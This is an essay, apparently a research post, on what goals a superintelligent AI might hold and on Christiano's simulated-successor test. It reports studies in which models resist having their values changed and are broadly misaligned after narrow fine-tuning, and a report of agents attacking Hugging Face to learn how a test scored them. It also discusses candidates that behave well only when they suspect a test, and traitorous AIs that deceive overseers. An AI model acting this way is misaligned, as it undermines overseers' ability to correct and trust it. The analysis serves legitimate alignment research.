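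The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle in which the model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. The models' values also became more alike as the models grew, probably because developers train them on overlapping data.

Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were generally more averse to gaining power by force, but they were also more opposed to having their values changed.

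A consistent ranking of the 500 outcomes is good evidence that a model has preferences of some kind, but weak evidence about how many of them are final goals. These values look broad because the researchers chose a list that covers pets, politics and human lives. A paperclip maximizer could also rank everything on that list, by how many paperclips each outcome would lead to.

Later studies have made even the consistency less impressive. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements. A model with coherent preferences should choose a more attractive version at least as often as a less attractive one.

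| Model | Ladders in the right order, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict because one small dip on a ladder counts as a failure. Seven different scores in random order would pass only once in 5,040 attempts, so even Nano's 25.3% suggests some order, although a version that always won or always lost would pass too. Mazeika and colleagues had found that coherence steadily increased with size. It didn't here, but every model in the table was more coherent when it had time to reason.

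The setting in which a model makes a choice also affects how it weighs outcomes. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. The models made these choices either with no surrounding task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of their values stayed the same across settings, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A model that traded ten lives for one in an essay might therefore trade 25 for one, or four for one, in a video script. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also reports a stable core of values in advanced models, but finds that their answers shift when the same question is repeated.

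The most surprising result comes from Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which found little sign that models write better for outcomes they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences, and predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Judges who didn't know about the offer compared the entries. Those written for an outcome the model preferred won 51.2% of the time, about what chance would produce.

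When Zhou and Ackerman urged the models to try hard, their entries won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could have done better. Their entries got worse when winning would have funded something harmful. A paperclip maximizer offered paperclips for winning would have written the best essay it could, if it believed the offer. The models' preferences affect which option they choose, but in this experiment those preferences didn't work like goals that an agent strives for. The models may not have believed the offers, though then it is odd that the harmful ones made their entries worse.

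### When narrow training goes wrong

A misaligned AI might also get its goals from an accident in training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered ordinary programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some in favor of harming humanity.

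OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect and also produced it by training on bad advice in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, give a misalignment rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. They also repeated the original experiment on a smaller open model and found misalignment in 6.6% of coherent answers, close to the 4.7% that Betley's team reported.

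How developers train the model can matter more than what they train it on. Drake and Eberstadt trained another version of that model on the same insecure code in two ways. With a low-compute method that makes only a restricted kind of change to the model, 3.4% of answers were misaligned. When training could adjust every number in the model, the rate was 0.3%. The low-compute method seems to have activated a malicious character that the model had already learned from human writing. Drake and Eberstadt isolated a pattern of internal activity linked to this character and added it to a model that hadn't gone through the harmful training. About 2.8% of that model's answers became misaligned, compared with about 1.1% when they added random patterns.

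An evil character may not fully explain broad misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and training on the most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser degree. This fits the idea that further training can also make a model forget some of its earlier safety training. The researchers tried several training schedules, but none taught the narrow behavior without the broad side effects.

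These models behaved more like human villains than like systems obsessed with insecure code, which supports Barnett's claim that alignment failures will draw on human ideas. The results also support the reply to him, because a small amount of narrow training was enough to change which of those ideas the models acted on. Most answers stayed normal in nearly all these experiments, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the models had adopted a new final goal.

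### What models do with nothing to do

If curiosity came easily to AIs, they might show it when free to do anything. For the system card it published with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic let two copies of the model talk to each other without a task. In 90–100% of conversations, they soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, they used the word "consciousness" an average of about 96 times per conversation. Most ended in expressions of gratitude and cosmic unity, sometimes in Sanskrit or emojis, and sometimes in silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, and models also reached it within 50 turns in about 13% of tests when given a task or role.

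In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), Stefan Szeider gave agents a memory and let them keep acting for as long as the experiment ran. In 18 runs with six models, he saw three kinds of behaviour: some agents carried out projects of their own, some investigated how their own thinking worked, and some philosophized about what they were. Individual runs could be quite inventive, but certain models did the same kind of thing in every run.

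Different models also tend to produce the same ideas. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor about time. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers described time as a river or, less often, as a weaver. Answers to many other open-ended requests were similarly uniform.

This suggests repetition, with some variety within a single run. It is weak evidence about a paperclip maximizer, which always has something to do. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that hundreds of OpenAI agents had cooperated in an elaborate attack on the company Hugging Face, apparently to understand how a test was scoring them. The uniformity may also come partly from training models to give answers that most people like, in which case developers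 could reduce it. Still, what current models do with free time gives little reason to hope that AIs will fill space with varied thought simply because they are intelligent.

### Broad goals can still have narrow results

A superintelligence would probably not keep the inconsistent preferences found in current models. It could notice that it traded ten lives for one in one setting and four in another, and decide which rate to keep. Ajayi and colleagues saw an improvement when models had time to reason, which is weak evidence that reflection makes preferences more consistent. It doesn't indicate whether the consistent preferences would be broad or narrow.

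How a powerful AI uses its resources also depends on whether it values each additional unit of a thing less as it gets more of it. Suppose an AI wants paperclips, gardens and symphonies, with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and that each takes the same resources to make.

| What it wants | Weight | Share of resources if extra units never lose value | Share if their value falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 5 | 100% | 50% |
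| Gardens | 3 | 0% | 30% |
| Symphonies | 2 | 0% | 20% |

In the third column, the AI's utility is the number of each item multiplied by its weight, so a paperclip always adds more than a garden and the AI makes only paperclips. In the last column, the utility of each item is its weight multiplied by the logarithm of the number made. The millionth paperclip adds a millionth as much as the first, and the AI does best by dividing its resources in proportion to the weights. Two AIs with the same list of values could therefore produce different universes, one filled with a single item and the other with a mix.

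Mazeika and colleagues found that logarithmic curves often fitted the values of the models they tested very well, for example when the models compared different numbers of lives. On such a curve, each additional unit of something adds less value than the last, so a superintelligence that kept values like these would devote some resources to nearly everything it valued. But the curves were fitted to answers about quantities that appear in ordinary human writing, and nobody knows whether they would hold at the scale of galaxies. Zhou and Ackerman's results also cast doubt on whether such answers reveal what a model would work toward.

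Current models are most informative about an AI that takes control while it still resembles them. Such an AI probably wouldn't want only paperclips, and if its goals were stable enough for it to protect, they might keep something recognizably human, whether good or bad. Current models are much less informative about an AI that has spent centuries of subjective time in Byrnes's box. By then, its goals could depend mostly on the test that selected its ideas, and no one has run a comparable experiment.

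## Whether a reciprocity test could pick out a good successor

Developers can't yet predict what goals a powerful AI would end up with, so a test that works without a full list of those goals would be useful. Christiano's simulation scheme includes one. A candidate passes if, in our position, it would have handed its own world to a tested successor instead of gambling on alignment. Readers raised many objections to this test in the comments on his 2018 essay, and he answered several.

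### Predicting what strangers would do

One commenter doubted that people could predict an alien civilization's choices, since humans know very little about how alien minds would evolve or how alien societies would work. The commenter thought such prediction might be about as hard as alignment, because anyone who could predict evolved aliens that well could perhaps also align AIs made from evolutionary simulations. They would then not need to hand over to a successor.

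Christiano thought creating the aliens would be incredibly difficult, but predicting their behavior afterwards didn't sound so hard to him. The aliens would be no smarter than their makers, who could watch whether they were building the right kind of successor.

The commenter then noted that a simulated civilization has less computing power than the one simulating it, and any civilization it simulates has less still. If each civilization used a tenth of its computing power to simulate the next, the third simulation would have a thousandth of the original power. Makers who insisted on a complete simulation could therefore hand over only to smaller and smaller civilizations. To hand over to one of similar size, they would have to predict a decision that they lacked the computing power to simulate in full.

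Christiano replied that the makers need to simulate only the aliens' reactions to the results of their experiments, not the experiments themselves. Simulating a person who believes they have seen the result of an enormous computation takes little more computation than simulating the person. The makers could forge one report that the aliens' own candidate had passed and another that it had failed, and see how the aliens responded to each. They could also recruit some of the aliens to explain how their society makes important decisions.

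This is a good answer about how much computation the predictions need, but it leaves their accuracy uncertain. The commenter thought a method might be hinted at by logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before there is time to prove them. But its guarantees are weak here, because the amount of useful data grows at best with the logarithm of the size of the computation being predicted. A prediction about a computation of a trillion steps might draw on only twice as much data as a prediction about one of a million steps.

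### How accurate the test has to be

In the earlier example, 400 of 1,000 civilizations were willing to swap worlds and the test never went wrong. Suppose instead that it misjudges 10% of willing candidates and 10% of unwilling ones. Out of every 100 candidates, 36 of the 40 willing ones pass, as do 6 of the 60 unwilling ones, so only 36 of the 42 that pass, or about 86%, are willing. If the 400 swap on the basis of this test, about 343 of their worlds end up in willing hands, compared with 360 if they gamble on alignment.

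At an error rate of 5%, about 93% of those that pass are willing (38 of every 41). That leaves willing ones in control of 371 worlds, so swapping is better than gambling. The two are equal at an error rate of about 6.9%.

These figures assume that a world in unwilling hands is worth nothing, the same as extinction. The acceptable error rate changes if such a world is worth something, or if it is worse than nothing. In this table, a world in willing hands is worth 1.

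| Value of a world in unwilling hands | Share of successors that must be willing | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 95% | 3.4% |
| 0 | 90% | 6.9% |
| 0.3 | 86% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 14.3% |

If a world in unwilling hands were worth five-sixths as much as one in willing hands, the civilizations wouldn't need a test at all.

Christiano thought the share of willing civilizations would affect how much searching was needed but not much else. This is true only if the test is perfect. A flawed test passes some unwilling candidates, and they make up a larger share of the passes when willing civilizations are rarer. If unwilling successors are worth nothing, the error rate has to be below about 1.2% when 10% of civilizations are willing, and below about 0.11% when 1% are.

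The acceptable error rate also depends on the risk of extinction, and a cruder test is good enough if humanity is less likely to align AI. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, an essay written by a human with help from language models, points out that Christiano gave little basis for choosing a 10% risk. If 400 of 1,000 civilizations are willing, a 30% risk would allow an error rate of up to 22%, while a 1% risk would require an error rate below 0.7%.

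Errors also build up if the recipients hand over control again. The commenter who raised the problem of computing power pictured civilizations as points in a network, each passing control to others with some probability until one builds an aligned AI, goes extinct or stops for another reason. With a 5% error rate, about 93% of worlds are controlled by willing civilizations after one handover but only 86% after two, which is worse than the original gamble. The scheme therefore works best if the first recipients can align their own AI.

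The commenter suggested that civilizations might form something like a club. Its members would have a reasonable chance of solving alignment, would mostly hand over to one another when they failed, and would be easy to recognize without a detailed simulation. He or she doubted that this was the best strategy.

### Candidates that only look nice

Makers can reduce random errors by repeating the test, but this doesn't help against a candidate that fools them every time. Suppose one in ten of the unwilling civilizations suspects a test and behaves perfectly. With enough repetition, the makers could reject all the other 540, but the 60 pretenders would still pass, as would the 400 willing ones. Only 87% of those that passed would be willing, which is again worse than the gamble.

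Christiano's remedy is to give the candidates a convincing fake fossil record and sky. But his argument for why a *selfish* civilization would hand over control works only if that civilization suspects it is being tested, so its makers have to leave it permanently unsure.

*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* also argues that Christiano's essay relies heavily on the word "nice" without defining it precisely. Christiano does give it a narrow meaning, being willing to give simulated aliens control instead of risking extinction. But a civilization could be nice in this sense and still treat its own poor or its animals terribly. The makers would have to check for such things separately, and they would need some idea of which values they wanted in a successor to do so.

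The golden rule has a similar gap. One of Christiano's commenters imagined AIs that improve themselves by building better versions and discarding the old ones. An AI content to be discarded might think it fair to discard humans too, and it would be treating them as it wished to be treated.

Testing could also harm the candidates. In the example with a perfect test, the 400 willing civilizations simulate 1,000 others and refuse to let 600 of them out. If simulated people can suffer, each simulated history might contain as much suffering from war and disease as ours. Makers who took the golden rule seriously would have to ask whether they would accept being created for such a test, and what they owed to the civilizations that failed it.

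### A definition that refers to itself

A civilization that would hand over to anyone is a poor successor, so the makers are looking for one that hands over only to nice civilizations. This is circular, because "nice" is then defined in terms of itself. Christiano put the rule as a "scheme X", in which the makers let people out with a probability equal to the chance they think those people would run scheme X. The commenter thought that someone could probably make this precise, but that it would take some formal machinery.

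Logicians have solved a simpler version of the problem. In 2014 a group that included both Christiano and Yudkowsky described programs that play the *prisoner's dilemma* after reading each other's code. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Three of the programs are:

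- **CooperateBot**, which always cooperates;
- **FairBot**, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it;
- **PrudentBot**, which cooperates only if it can prove this and can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Against a program that always defects |
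|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs to know what the other will do first. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By the theorem, such a proof therefore exists.

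The circular definition of "nice" might have a similar solution, at least for civilizations that know each other's rules exactly. Christiano's makers would behave somewhat like PrudentBot, because they also refuse to cooperate with an indiscriminate giver. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because that wins more points at no risk, while the makers refuse because they don't want the next owner of their world to be chosen at random.

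### Reading an AI well enough to trade with it

Yudkowsky had these programs in mind in 2022 when he ruled out the trades Taylor suggested between agents who value different minds. FairBot and PrudentBot can cooperate safely because they read their opponent's code. Humans couldn't read an alien superintelligence that way, so if they cooperated they would "be nothing but CooperateBot". He feared the AI would be PrudentBot, able to see that humans would cooperate anyway, and would exploit them. Patrick LaVictoire, who had worked on the programs, found it heartbreaking to see the research used, validly, to argue that decision theory won't save us.

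Yudkowsky's objection is weaker against Christiano's original scheme, because the people running the simulation can repeat it as often as they like and are at least as smart as the candidates. It is much more serious for the AIs that companies actually build. A language model's training data may well include Christiano's essay, in which case the model could give the answer that passes the test.

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares argues against the idea that a paperclip maximizer would have game-theoretic reasons to leave humanity a few stars. He imagines people deciding whether to release an AI that they think has a 50% chance of spending half the universe on nice things. Their expected share is a quarter of the universe, which sounds better than they could hope for from the next AI. Soares thinks that people who reason like this would die, because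 they would release a traitorous AI as readily as an honest one, and the traitor could make twice as many paperclips by keeping the whole universe.

How good would people have to be at spotting traitors? Suppose they ask for a share *s* of the universe and spot a traitor with probability *d*. They release every honest AI, and an AI that they don't release gets nothing. An honest AI then keeps 1 − *s*, while a traitor can expect 1 − *d*, so honesty pays only if

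*d* > *s*.

People must be able to catch a larger share of traitors than the share of the universe they want to get. Getting 1% requires catching only slightly more than 1% of traitors, but getting half requires catching more than half. A paperclip maximizer that had to achieve 90% of the possible value, as a good successor does, would have to give up about 90% of its resources, so people would need to catch more than 90% of traitors. They would also have to predict what the AI would do long after its release, when they could no longer punish it for breaking its word.

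### A value or a strategy?

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, worried in a comment that Christiano might be counting the golden rule twice, as a value and as a strategy. Counting it twice can change whether people should hand control to a successor.

Suppose our world is worth 100 to us, so the gamble on alignment is worth 90. Someone who finds the golden rule compelling might conclude that aliens getting what they want matters half as much as us getting what we want, which makes handing it over worth 50. Handing it over is also evidence that distant civilizations will give worlds to beings like us, which they might value at 45. The total of 95 exceeds 90, so they should hand it over. But perhaps they care about fairness to aliens only because fairness tends to bring benefits like this. The 50 and the 45 would then largely be the same consideration counted twice, and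 the gamble would be better.

Another commenter wondered whether people do something similar with friends and family, whom they care about for their own sake and also benefit from helping. If so, double counting is ordinary, and it isn't obvious that people should try to stop.

A test of behaviour can't easily separate the two motives. *How does one tell apart results in ethics and decision theory* describes two hypothetical AIs, Angel-4 and DeepSaint-2, that decide for different reasons not to occupy many star systems. Angel-4's reason might be acausal trade. If it found out that its trading partners didn't exist, it might start to expand, while an AI that thought expansion was wrong presumably still wouldn't. Until then, the two would behave the same way. The makers in Christiano's scenario face the same problem with a civilization that gives up its world, since it could be acting out of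 kindness or as part of a bargain.

The motive matters less for what Dai called an indirectly good successor. A directly good successor has to match the gamble's value of 0.9 through its use of our galaxies alone. An indirectly good one could use them in a way worth only 0.2 to us and still match the gamble, if handing over to it went along with distant gifts worth 0.7.

Christiano found the distinction between directly and indirectly good successors muddled, partly because it depends on how much people imagine forgetting behind the veil of ignorance. If they forget only which planet they come from, the aliens' gains still belong to someone else. If they also forget their own values, they might turn out to share the aliens' values, and a successor that had seemed only indirectly good could count as directly good.

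Some readers thought it would be simpler to look at a successor's values. One argued that if people would be happy to hand over to some AI, it must share enough of their values to be aligned in the sense that matters. Christiano uses "aligned" more narrowly, for an AI that is trying to do what its operators want, so an AI could share many human values and still be unaligned by his definition. Another reader suggested asking, "could I imagine wanting that by only changing non-essential facts?" This test would rule out a taste for paperclips if caring about other minds is an essential fact about a person, but the reader had no good answer as to which facts are essential.

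### Trading with agents nobody can meet

Indirectly good successors are worth choosing only if distant agents' decisions are linked to ours. Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2017 that these decisions could be linked, because a large enough universe probably contains many agents who reason, and so decide, much as we do.

For example, suppose two distant civilizations can each produce 10 units of what they value, or 8 units for themselves and 6 for the other. If both cooperate, each gets 14. A civilization that cooperates gives up 2 units, so cooperating is worthwhile if it raises the estimated chance that the other cooperates by more than a third, because an added one-third chance of receiving 6 units is worth 2.

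In 2023 Lukas Finnveden looked at what this kind of cooperation would mean for AI, including whether human choices are evidence of what AIs elsewhere will choose. The evidence could be weak, because an advanced AI would know far more than people do now. Some researchers building on Oesterheld's work expect AIs to think of this kind of cooperation before they can estimate how many humans across the universe cooperate. An AI in that position should commit itself to genuine cooperation so that others will make similar commitments. If it learned the number first, it might see no reason to do its part.

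Greenblatt estimates that such trades are very valuable, but Soares says it is a mistake to think that agents who reason this way are friendly to one another. They cooperate when it gets them more of what they want. A sceptic in a related discussion imagined humans promising to reward the AIs of distant species. The humans can't see anyone they hope to trade with and don't know how to make their rewards depend on whether the other side reciprocates, so, like CooperateBot, they would be offering to cooperate whatever the other side did. The sceptic asked why competent aliens would accept such an offer.

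Dai has more recently raised another worry, that after a lot of reflection both humans and AIs might conclude that they should have selfish values but cooperate with other strong agents for strategic reasons. If people had already handed over power, the AIs would serve their own values by cooperating with one another and with powerful agents elsewhere, while humans would have nothing left to offer. A candidate could therefore cooperate very well with its equals and still do nothing for us.

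Byrnes, who was defending the idea of giving brain-like AIs humanlike social instincts, agreed that cooperation doesn't require friendship or compassion, because a calculation of costs and benefits is enough. But a universe without such feelings seemed bad to him, and he found it hard to believe that further reflection would change his mind. He thought an AI could have these feelings if its designers gave it the right innate drives. The designers would also have to think carefully about whether the feelings would be directed at humans, other AIs or teddy bears.

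### Being nicer than Clippy

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith describes a broader kind of decency that doesn't depend on getting anything back. ("Clippy" is his name for the paperclip maximizer.) He thinks being nice partly means giving other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. If aliens don't want to die, that is in itself a reason not to kill them. Niceness requires treating the aliens with respect and helping them when that takes little effort, but it doesn't require adopting their goals. He thinks humans should try to be agents that aliens wouldn't fear if they learned they were about to create us.

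Carlsmith separates the worry that AIs will kill people and take their property from the worry that AIs will put the universe to worthless uses. To show the difference, he imagines a group of kind, law-abiding humans who spend most of their own money on making paperclips. They are unusually productive, and through honest trade they gradually become more powerful than everyone else combined. Nobody gets hurt, and the other humans keep plenty of space for whatever they enjoy, but nearly all the resources of the future go into paperclips.

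He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but more like losing a race to settle empty land than like being invaded, murdered or robbed. These people would probably pass any reasonable test of how they treat others, and might well have agreed to swap worlds. They would still be terrible successors by the direct standard, because of what they would do with the galaxies. So for an agent's future to be good, the agent must want something worth having, and being willing to trade or even truly kind is not enough.

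This is one reason to prefer sharing the future to handing all of it over. Yudkowsky once proposed that a very advanced aligned AI should carry out what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. He included everyone, not only the programmers, partly because this was fair. Carlsmith thinks the same reasons could apply to AIs whose welfare matters and who already live alongside humans when the decision is made. He would still not tolerate AIs that wanted to murder people, keep slaves or torture anyone on their own property. A peaceful paperclip maker could receive a share of the future even if it were not a good enough successor to receive all of it.

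### Could a paperclip maximizer pass?

A paperclip maximizer would fail Carlsmith's standard, since it gives no weight to anyone else's preferences. But it could pass Christiano's test for purely strategic reasons. Suppose 10 of the 400 willing civilizations want only paperclips. If they all gamble on alignment, they can expect to keep 9 worlds. If all 400 make tested swaps and the tests are perfect, paperclip makers can expect to hold 10. An updateless paperclip maximizer should therefore agree to the scheme, and it could do so sincerely.

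This is fair from behind the veil of ignorance, because every kind of willing civilization gains in the same proportion. But one in 40 successors would fill its new galaxies with paperclips. The people who handed over to such a successor could take comfort only in the chance that civilizations with values like theirs had received worlds elsewhere.

This assumes that the candidates come from the same mixture of civilizations as their makers. A paperclip maximizer that a company trained on Earth would not, so even a sincere promise from it would be much weaker evidence that anyone elsewhere was giving worlds to beings like us. It would also never have had a world to give up, so claiming that it would have given one up would not reduce the number of paperclips it could make.
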